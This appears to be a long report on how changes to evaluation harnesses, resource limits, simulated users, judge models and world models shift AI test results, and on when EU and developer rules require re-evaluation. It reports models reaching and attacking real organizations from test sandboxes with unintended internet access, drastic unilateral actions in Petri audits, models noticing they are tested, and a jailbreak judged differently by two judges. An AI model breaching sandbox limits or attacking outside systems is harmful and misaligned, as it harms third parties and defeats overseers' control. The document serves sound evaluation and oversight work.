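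Anthropic repeated the experiment with other Claude models and found that the effect had the same direction but varied in size. It hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. On SWE-bench, it ran 227 problems ten times each and raised the memory to as much as five times the baseline, which increased the score by 1.54 points. The post gives no p-value for this increase. If 70 percent of runs succeed and all runs are independent, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 2.7 points between two sets of 2,270 runs. Using the same problems in both sets reduces that noise, but the SWE-bench result is still much weaker evidence than the Terminal-Bench result.

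Anthropic recommends specifying the guarantee and the ceiling separately, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels "fall within noise of each other". By that criterion, it considers 3x a reasonable ceiling for Terminal-Bench 2.0. This criterion has the same weakness as METR's t-tests, because a noisier experiment makes a wider band look harmless. If the p-value of 0.40 comes from an ordinary comparison of 1x with 3x, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 points, which includes the whole 6-point effect of removing the ceiling. Showing that the two settings are equivalent to within, say, 2 points would have required more runs.

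Anthropic also advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations are documented and match. Its staff have noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but they haven't measured this.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method: its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the results, including a flat eight hours per task. Leading models now rarely run out of time. But Claude Sonnet 5, which used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, still sometimes hit the time limit or its cap on output length. The maintainers say that a setting they hadn't enabled, which allows longer outputs, might have helped. A limit that is harmless for one model can hold back another, so evaluators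 have to recalibrate when a new model works differently.

A container's memory limit can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model can't carry out a cyberattack because it failed every attempt, but several attempts ended when the container ran out of memory. An attacker can rent a machine with more memory, where the model might succeed. When a safety argument rests on what a model can't do, testing with generous resource limits is therefore the more cautious choice.

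### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

Changing the harness can affect a score far more than memory does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

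The Standard harness gives every company's models the same interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
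|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, 62.7 percent from maximum and 99.9 percent from "high". When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum and 45 at high. Effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, so any claim that more reasoning improves the score should specify the harness. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

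Press reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement. The article's title overcorrects, because crediting the harness alone would require knowing how GPT-5.6 Sol performs in the Provider Adapter, and the published comparison doesn't include that run.

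An evaluator should choose the score that fits the intended use. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models. If a company will deploy Astra with OpenAI's memory features, those features belong to the system under test, and a safety test without them would evaluate a much weaker agent. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels. The labels matter more than usual because the evaluator can't see the preserved reasoning and OpenAI can change how it is stored. As with any hosted model, the evaluator can record only the date and which features were on.

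### Test environments with an open connection

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached real organizations from test environments that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the environments of an outside testing firm, Irregular, had it, and neither company knew. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 runs. In August, Meta attributed a similar incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's case became public in September through Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google said its partner had since changed its testing processes,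 according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. The evaluations resumed under new practices, including verifying the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation.

Pinning would not have caught the open connection, because the prompt, the image and the tasks could all have matched their hashes while it was open. Even the runs in which nothing went wrong did not match the described conditions, and an agent with internet access may find answers that the test was meant to withhold. The configuration record for the simulated office would not reveal an open connection either, because its network row is marked "Closed" and nobody has checked.

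The companies' accounts also differ. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic counts three incidents in three scenarios. Anthropic says there was a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup. If both companies had signed off on the network setting, they would have discovered the misunderstanding. A log of the actual connections would make it easier to tell which scenarios had the fault.

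Reading transcripts afterward is a poor substitute for checking the configuration. Anthropic found the problem in six of its 141,006 runs, so a reviewer reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. A script that tried to open an outside connection would have succeeded whenever one was available, even if the agent never used it.

Irregular adds a reason to repeat such checks. Somebody may later register a scenario's fictional company name as a real web address. The stored files stay the same, but the address now belongs to a stranger. Irregular therefore calls for reviewing and revalidating evaluations before each run, much more often than the yearly tests of a flight simulator. An automated lookup of every name in a scenario would take seconds.

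Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the prompt gives an instruction rather than a claim that could be false. The change is sensible, but under Inspect Evals' rule a changed prompt raises the task number, so an evaluator who adopts the new wording needs a bridging study before comparing the results with last year's.

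### What to add to the record

The sample record for the simulated office already has rows for the harness version, image, time limit and reasoning effort. An agent test needs these further entries.

| Field | Sample entry | How the evaluator obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and package versions | Task 4-D; release number of the collection | From the log |
| Memory and processor | 4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB ceiling; 2 cores guaranteed, 6 at most | From the settings, compared with the running container |
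| Runs lost to infrastructure errors | 14 of 1,200; repeated once, then excluded | From the log |
| Context handling | Agent keeps its own notes; provider's stored reasoning off | From the harness settings |
| Time and load | Three weekdays, mornings and evenings; 20 runs at once | From the log |
| Network, intended | Closed, except for the connection to the model | Agreed in writing with any outside tester |
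| Network, observed | No outside connection from any of six machines, before and after each run | By a script that tries to connect |

The last row has to come from inspecting the running environment. Before the agent starts, a script on each simulated machine tries to reach several outside addresses that the evaluator controls. Every attempt should fail. The script has to run on all the machines because the agent may move to a container with different settings. If any attempt succeeds, the harness cancels the run and alerts a person.

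The same script can read the memory limit that the container software actually applied. This would have shown Anthropic that its cluster was enforcing the recommended memory as a hard limit. The script can't detect an unknown flaw in the sandbox or a connection that opens halfway through a run. For those problems, Anthropic asks testers to monitor each run live and end it if the agent leaves the agreed scope.

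## Simulators that are themselves AI models

In many agent tests, a second AI model simulates part of the environment. It may play a customer, write a tool's output, steer the conversation toward risky situations or grade the transcript. If a provider hosts this model, evaluators can't fix its version. The provider can also withdraw it, and then nobody outside the company can run the old version of the test platform.

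| Part that a model plays | What identifies its version | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or colleague | Model version, instructions, temperature, reasoning setting | The provider (model); the evaluator (the rest) |
| Tool | Model version, description of the tool, instructions for inventing results | The provider; the evaluator |
| Auditor | Model version, scenario instructions, release of the auditing software | The provider; the evaluator; the software's maintainers |
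| Judge | Model version, grading instructions, scale, code that reads its answers | The provider; the evaluator |
| Learned world model | Weights, training data, sampling settings | Its developer |

A provider can also remove a setting that a simulator uses. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the October 21, 2026 version of its API. If an evaluator's records show that a simulated colleague ran at a temperature of 0.7, the evaluator can reproduce that setting only with an older version of the API and an older Claude model.

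### Simulated customers

The tau-bench family of tests measures how well an agent handles customer service. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent looks up orders, applies company policy and changes a database. A program then compares the database with the correct result.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4 percent with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer to 79.6 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each of the seven customers did each task only once, but if the customers had been identical, chance alone would typically have produced a range of only about 6 points.

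The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbade. One opened a call with a name and phone number. Giving information early barely affected the score, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations. A customer who volunteers identifying details can't be used to test whether the agent checks a caller's identity.

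On the telecom tasks, the agent scored 94.7 percent whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. But as graded by another model, Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47 percent of conversations, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Comparing only the agent's scores in a bridging study would have made the two simulators look interchangeable.

Switching the simulated customer to a newer model in the same family can also change the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks. It succeeded in 67.0 percent of them with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. With three runs each, the difference is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The newer model may play the customer better, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

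### How well they match real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer on 165 tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8 percent. These models were more cooperative than people and revealed more at the start. Twenty-nine percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

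The human figure also has weaknesses, because the participants were acting out a script and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that GPT-5 rated good enough.

They also tried to make GPT-5-mini more lifelike by telling it to reveal information gradually, hesitate and show frustration. On 50 tasks it became less polite, as intended, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The average gap between simulated and human success rates, measured across groups of easy and hard tasks, grew from 18 to 29 points. Changing the instructions produced a different and worse simulator, even though the model stayed the same.

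A simulator can roughly match the average success rate with real people and still be inaccurate for particular groups of tasks. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent, for an average of 50 percent. With participants in the United States, the average was close, at 45.2 percent. But on tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with people 30.8 percent of the time, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time. Some of this gap probably arises because the tasks were sorted using only five runs each. If the agent failed a task five times through bad luck, it would tend to do better on a rerun, even with the same simulated customer.

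The simulated customer was also a better stand-in for speakers of Standard American English than for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6 percent of tasks with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second. An evaluator who validates a simulated customer therefore has to record which people it was compared with.

Both studies measured success rather than safety. A patient, cooperative customer probably puts less pressure on an agent to break rules, but these figures don't measure how much that lowers the rate of unsafe behavior.

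### Automated auditors

ToolEmu, a test environment from 2023, used a language model to write the results of an agent's tool calls, so testers could try risky tools without building them. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. It says Petri's auditor model can send messages to the target model, invent tools, make up their results and rewind the conversation. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

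Anthropic no longer controls the AI test tool Petri. It handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately.

A Petri score means little unless the report names the auditor and judge models. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 in both roles, while *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors and three judges, and reported averages over the resulting 1,086 scores for each target. Losing one judge could change these averages even if every target behaved as before.

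Making the simulation more realistic can also shift the results. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible moves. Claude models then remarked less often that they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3 percent. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Staff who read the transcripts found that this was probably because opportunities for misconduct had become less conspicuous and some models missed them. Someone comparing results from the two versions could mistake the drop in drastic actions for better behavior. Counting only runs that reached the hazard, as in the simulated office, would reduce the problem.

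*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) handles a similar change well. It uses the same judge to score transcripts from the old and new setups, so a change of judge can't explain the result, and it reports paired differences with their intervals.

### Replacing the judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the effect of replacing a judge model with a newer release of the same model. Both releases scored the same machine-learning research proposals under the same instructions.

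| Replacement | Shift in average score | Turnover among the top 30% of proposals | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | Mostly a general shift in scores |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, within chance | 39% | Direction of the shift depends on the proposal's quality |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 93% of proposals got the same score |

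The new Mistral judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read a few of its reviews might not have noticed anything wrong.

Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if only the overall level of scores has shifted, rescoring everything if the ranking has changed, and not using a judge that can no longer distinguish good from bad. They propose about 200 gradings of reference items to find out which case applies. This check correctly identified the case for two later pairs of judges, but they had set its thresholds after seeing much of their data. Recalibration also looks weak, because a formula that converted old scores into new ones removed less than 8 percent of the disagreement about individual proposals.

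Judges can also disagree about safety transcripts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier study of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training. With a rule-based judge, the jailbreak's success rate was 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64 and 36 percent, so changing the judge changed which model looked safer.

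Many replacements may do no such harm. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two judges ranked eight models in the same order. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that moving from one MiniMax release to the next changed a judge's accuracy by at most 2.2 points, with no significant differences. But replacing a very small Qwen3 judge with a larger one raised accuracy on one dataset from 46.3 to 61.7 percent. The size of the effect is hard to guess from a release number, so the evaluator has to measure it.

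A new agent can also make an unchanged judge unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges on 6,442 human-checked samples. Judges validated on one model's answers did worse on another's, and on average they did only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. When the company in the office example switches to a new agent, the evaluator should have people grade some of the new transcripts before relying on the old judge.

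### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera image from the current image and a robot's action. Repeating the prediction produces a video of the robot at work without hand-written physics equations. Developers can generate traffic scenes for automated cars in the same way. Often the platform includes a second AI model that classifies whether the robot in the video succeeded.

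*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) validates a world model called HF-WM against real trials. Six robot-control programs each attempted the same 90 sessions on real robots. HF-WM then generated a video of each attempt from its first image and the program's recorded actions. GPT-5 judged the 540 videos, which gave each program a predicted success rate. Across the six programs, the predicted and real success rates had a linear correlation of 0.983.

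This is a strong result, but the correlation was calculated from six points. The programs also never saw the generated pictures, so they couldn't react to errors in them. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 20 real and 50 simulated runs for each program and found a lower correlation, 0.877, on different tasks.

Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If three programs succeed 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time and the world model predicts 40, 60 and 80, the correlation is 1, but each prediction is 20 points too high. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both its original and its further-trained world model made tasks easier than they really were. Such a bias may be acceptable for choosing the better of two programs, but not for claiming that a robot drops fewer than 5 percent of the glasses it carries.

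An engineer who corrects the friction in an ordinary simulator can identify the equation that changed. Retraining a world model can alter weights throughout the network, so nobody can list in advance which scenes it will simulate differently. For example, training on new videos of cups might change how the model simulates a drawer opening. A retrained world model is therefore a new simulator, even if it keeps its name.

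Experiments show that the effect can be large and uneven. *Physical Canvas* (2026) ran the same three robot programs in two world models, one trained with extra signals about the state of the scene. The extra signals raised the average correlation with real outcomes from 0.602 to 0.885. The gain was large for tasks with test tubes and blocks and minimal for a Rubik's Cube. In *DreamTrue* (2026), further training of a world model cut its average error in predicting success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator. Before that training, the model often showed failed grasps as successes, so its earlier results don't carry over to the improved version.

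If the developer has added the old real trials to the training data, they count only as calibration evidence, and revalidation needs new ones.

Changing a world model's settings can alter evaluation results even if the model isn't retrained. World models often generate each image in several steps, and using fewer steps saves time. With only two steps, the robot program Octo scored higher than OpenVLA in some of the models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), although OpenVLA did better on real robots. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* recommends validating a learned environment for its intended use and recording the simulator's version. That record should include the number of steps.

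### When a provider withdraws the model

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers then lose access to the model for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but outside evaluators can't currently use them.

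Petri 2.0 was released on January 22, 2026. One of its auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was retired on November 30, and one of its judges, Claude Opus 4.5, is due to be retired on January 22, 2027. Another judge was Gemini 3 Pro. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, on Google's forum, a user complains that Google announced on February 26 that the preview version would shut down on March 9, which is 11 days' notice. According to a reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, on the same forum, preview models should get at least two weeks' notice.

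Research on simulated customers has the same problem. Anthropic has retired five of the six Claude models that Zhou and colleagues used as customers, and both Claude models involved in the 9-point difference that Seshadri and colleagues reported. Amazon Bedrock and some other platforms set their own retirement dates, so an old model may remain available there for a while, but using it there means changing the provider.

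OpenAI's *Deprecations* records six months' notice for a group of older audio and transcription models. A copy of the company's schedule in the forum thread *Clarification needed* gives December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. If that version was used to judge HF-WM's videos, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat the validation exactly after that date.

The user who started that thread asked whether the short name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated version was gone, and which model it would then reach. A name that stops working is safer for an evaluator than one that switches to another model, because a failed request can't produce a misleading score.

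The announcement that a model will be retired should trigger a bridging study, while both models can still be run. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments, so an evaluator who runs a test once a year may not be notified. Checking the list of retirements every month would leave at least four weeks for a comparison under a 60-day policy. A preview model retired with two weeks' notice may be gone before the next check, which is a good reason to keep preview models out of a platform that has to last.

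### What an evaluator can keep

The surest protection is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and store a copy of the weights with their hash. The evaluator can then run the old simulator for as long as suitable hardware and software exist. This need not reduce realism much. In Jain and Sandhu, the open model Gemma 31B followed all its instructions in 84.5 percent of conversations and cost less than a third as much as the best hosted model, which did so in 86.4 percent. The most humanlike simulated customer in Zhou and colleagues was also an open model, DeepSeek-V3.1, though it scored 76.0 compared with 92.7 for people.

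A stored model can become outdated. One that simulates a customer won't include fraud tactics invented after it was saved, and one used as a judge may miss new ways of cheating. An evaluator could keep an open-weight model as a fixed reference and run a newer model beside it.

If a provider hosts the old model, the evaluator can run both the old model and its replacement before the withdrawal. Suppose the model plays the simulated colleagues, and the true unsafe rate is 3 percent with either version. To measure the difference to within 1 percentage point, the evaluator needs about 2,240 runs with each version that reach the hazard. A third of runs never reach it, so the evaluator needs about 3,400 runs with each version, nearly three times the original test. The result holds only for the agents in the comparison. A later agent may respond differently to the new colleagues, and nobody will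 be able to run it with the old ones. METR had the reverse problem when providers withdrew models under test that it might have re-tested.

Stored transcripts are most useful when the judge model becomes unavailable. Its old scores are already on file, so the evaluator can have a new judge grade the same transcripts at any time and compare the two sets of scores. Human grades are useful here because no provider can withdraw them. However, the evaluator can no longer score new transcripts with the old judge.

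Rescoring old transcripts isn't enough when the simulated customer or auditor changes. A different customer would have asked something else in the second message, and the transcript doesn't contain the agent's answer to that question.

The evaluator also has to store the judge's raw answers. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated which of two responses was better, and some pairs became much more accurate. But the program saved only the verdicts, and it recorded a vote for response A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first answer. Without the raw text, nobody can tell how many of those votes the judges actually cast.

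## Frontier AI rules: what obliges a developer to evaluate again

The main rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly require a new evaluation when the model or its use changes. They rarely require one when the simulator or harness changes. The clearest exception is a clause in the EU's code of practice that can require a developer to redo an assessment if its tests were misleading.

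That clause is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers large-scale risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The table compares it with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and with two company policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Text | Change in the model or its use | Elapsed time | Fault or change in the test platform |
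|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | New model; materially different capabilities, tools or use; serious incident or near miss | Six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Developments that undermine the tests' validity, or other signs that the assessment is inaccurate |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance; new intended purpose | Four or five years, where an outside body's certificate needs renewal | None |
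| Anthropic | Public model significantly more capable than those already analyzed; internal model with significantly greater risks | New Risk Report every three to six months | None |
| OpenAI | New frontier model; change that makes an earlier report inapplicable; unexpected gain in capability | No fixed interval | Occasional deeper checks of the quick tests |

### When the EU code requires an update

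The code is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission could enforce from August 2, 2026. The people who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations this chapter covers.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code writes a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. It has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

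1. A condition that the company itself had listed as defeating the justification has come true.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing power per answer.
3. People use the model differently, or companies build it into different products.
4. A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
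5. Developments have materially undermined the external validity of the evaluations, materially improved the available test methods, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The fifth ground covers the test platform. A result loses external validity if, for example, the simulated office no longer resembles real ones. A bug in the scoring software makes the result wrong even as a description of the test, which the code calls a lack of internal validity. The fifth ground doesn't name internal validity, but a serious scoring bug would fit its last part.

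To make an update, the company has to repeat the full process of identifying risks, analyzing them (which includes evaluating the model) and deciding whether they are acceptable. It may reuse the parts of its earlier assessment that are still appropriate. A result from a faulty harness presumably isn't, so the company would have to run that evaluation again. The code therefore requires the company to repeat a faulty evaluation, but only if the fault could undermine the case for releasing the model.

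Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and applies them from 40 percent to leave a safety margin of 10 percentage points. It then discovers that a strict memory limit was killing some runs, as in Anthropic's coding tests, and lowering scores by 6 points. A model that scored 36 percent should have scored 42, so the reason for releasing it without those safeguards no longer holds. If the model had scored 15 percent, its corrected score of 21 would still be below 40, and the company could reasonably correct the figure without a new assessment.

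The code ties the duty to evaluate again more closely to the danger than the reactor rule does, because the rule's 50 °F threshold ignores how close a plant is to the limit. But the company decides what is material, and the code gives the AI Office no number for checking that decision.

The code also doesn't treat an ordinary harness upgrade as a ground for an update, and no clause requires a bridging study. An upgrade matters if the harness is part of the product, because the code requires companies to test a model with tools and scaffolding equivalent to those they expect in use. New memory features like those OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra could therefore fall under the second or third ground.

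A platform fault can also count because of its consequences. If a model breaks into a real organization through a test environment's accidental internet connection, as happened in 2026, the break-in may be a serious incident or near miss under the fourth ground. If no model uses the connection, the company has to rely on the fifth ground.

The deadlines are stricter for changes to the model than for faults in its tests. If a company deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If it discovers a fault in its tests, it should finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time", and the code doesn't require it to withdraw the model in the meantime. Once the company has approved the update, it normally has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

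### Exceptions that depend on old test results

The code also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

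All three exceptions concern models. If a model stays the same for two years, the company can skip every six-month update, even though the simulated office may have become outdated. Flight simulator operators, by contrast, have to repeat their tests every year even if nothing has changed.

Under the third exception, a model can count as similarly safe only if it scores no higher than a reference model on quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If it does count as similarly safe, the developer can also skip evaluation by independent outsiders. The code allows minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk.

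Suppose the reference model scored 70 percent on last year's harness and the new model scores 69 percent on this year's. If the new harness lowers scores by 4 points, the new model would have scored 73 percent on the old harness and might not qualify. The code requires a safety margin for measurement error but doesn't require the company to test both models on the same harness.

An error in a reference model's evaluation can also affect later models that rely on it, and several could rely on the same one. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because its own evaluation was faulty, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

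### Triggers a company writes for itself

Under the first ground, companies can set their own triggers for the test platform. Each Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A company could write that the justification fails if the judge agrees with human graders on fewer than 90 percent of transcripts, or if more than 2 percent of runs end in infrastructure errors. Either event would then be grounds for an update. US medical device manufacturers make similar plans, but they agree on them with the regulator in advance, whereas a company can write these conditions without the AI Office's approval.

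In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28 to explain how it meets this code and a California law, OpenAI (2026) commits to documenting such conditions. The framework also treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better scaffolding may later bring out more. This is a sensible precaution against a harness that limits a model's performance, but it doesn't help with a simulator that makes a model look safer than it is.

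The code also requires lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, which the company chooses and has to justify. The code's examples include elapsed time, training compute, development stage and user access. A company could make a new harness release a trigger point, but it doesn't have to.

### The AI Act's "substantial modification"

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider must show that its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

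If the provider of the ranking software unexpectedly replaces the model, the software may need a new assessment. It would also need one if the provider kept the same model but started selling the software for choosing which employees to dismiss. Discovering that the simulated applicants used in testing had the wrong qualifications would not count as a substantial modification, because the software would be unchanged. The provider might still have to act if corrected tests showed that the system broke the Act's requirements. That duty would come from the system's failure to comply, which someone would have to repeat the tests to discover.

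For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act doesn't count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

### What the developers' own policies require

Anthropic's policy, in the version effective July 8, 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's public models and its riskier internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. The policy doesn't list incidents or faults in an evaluation as triggers for this analysis.

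Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to present evaluation results, but it doesn't require the company to run the evaluations again for each report. Anthropic must also describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report, but it doesn't have to describe changes in the test platform. A reader comparing two reports may therefore be unable to tell whether a different score comes from a change in the model or in the platform.

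OpenAI evaluates models during development and before deployment. Its Preparedness Framework also covers some changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them, if the change means that the earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes further evaluations that the company ran after an early assessment suggested that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI then concluded that Astra had reached that level.

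The framework also comes closer than Anthropic's policy to requiring validation of the tests. OpenAI relies on quick tests that it can repeat for many releases and plans "periodic deeper dives" to check them. For example, experts might spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model that the quick tests had rated harmless, and success would show that those tests were misleading. But the framework sets no interval for these checks and doesn't tie them to changes in the software.

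*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, and the new version doesn't seem to have been published. In November the company announced separate safeguards for models in development. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, models are trained without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A platform fault triggers the stop, but its purpose is containment, so an evaluator would still have to decide whether results from before the stop are usable.

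Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties re-evaluation to changes in the model, and its triggers were originally numerical. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead calls for a further assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

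### What developers have to record

Under the EU code, a company must explain in its Model Report how it ran its evaluations, which tasks it used, how it scored them and how it brought out the model's abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. The code doesn't specifically require the company to state which versions of the harness, simulator or judge it used, though each update of the report must have a version number and a list of changes.

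The code requires evaluations to be reproducible and suggests several ways to show that they are. For example, a company may give the AI Office its evaluation code and computing environment, which would preserve most of the platform, or point to a successful reproduction by outsiders. Companies must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after releasing the model. Unlike the toolchain that EU vehicle manufacturers have to store, this description cannot be rerun.

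The code does require companies to give evaluation teams enough computing power for repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. The memory limit in Anthropic's coding tests is a platform fault of this kind. The clause is less useful for a judge that misses unsafe acts, because correcting the judge would reveal worse behavior rather than greater capability.

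In the United States, NIST released an initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), with comments open until March 31, 2026. It isn't clear whether a final version has followed. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, so they can't oblige a developer to record a harness version or repeat an evaluation.

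The International Network's guide does not cover tests of agents, although the Network says many of the practices apply to them. For scaffolds and sandboxes, the Network refers evaluators to NIST's document, among others. Advice on both is optional so far.

### The dispute over fixed triggers

Anthropic's policy once had two fixed triggers too, neither of which is in the current version. According to the policy's list of past changes, Anthropic revised it in October 2024 to require a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. The time limit had been three months, which Anthropic found led teams to test frequently at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods.

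In the same revision, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and its most accurate tests changed often. For a similar reason, it no longer lists the exact safeguards that future models will need, an approach it found "overly rigid".

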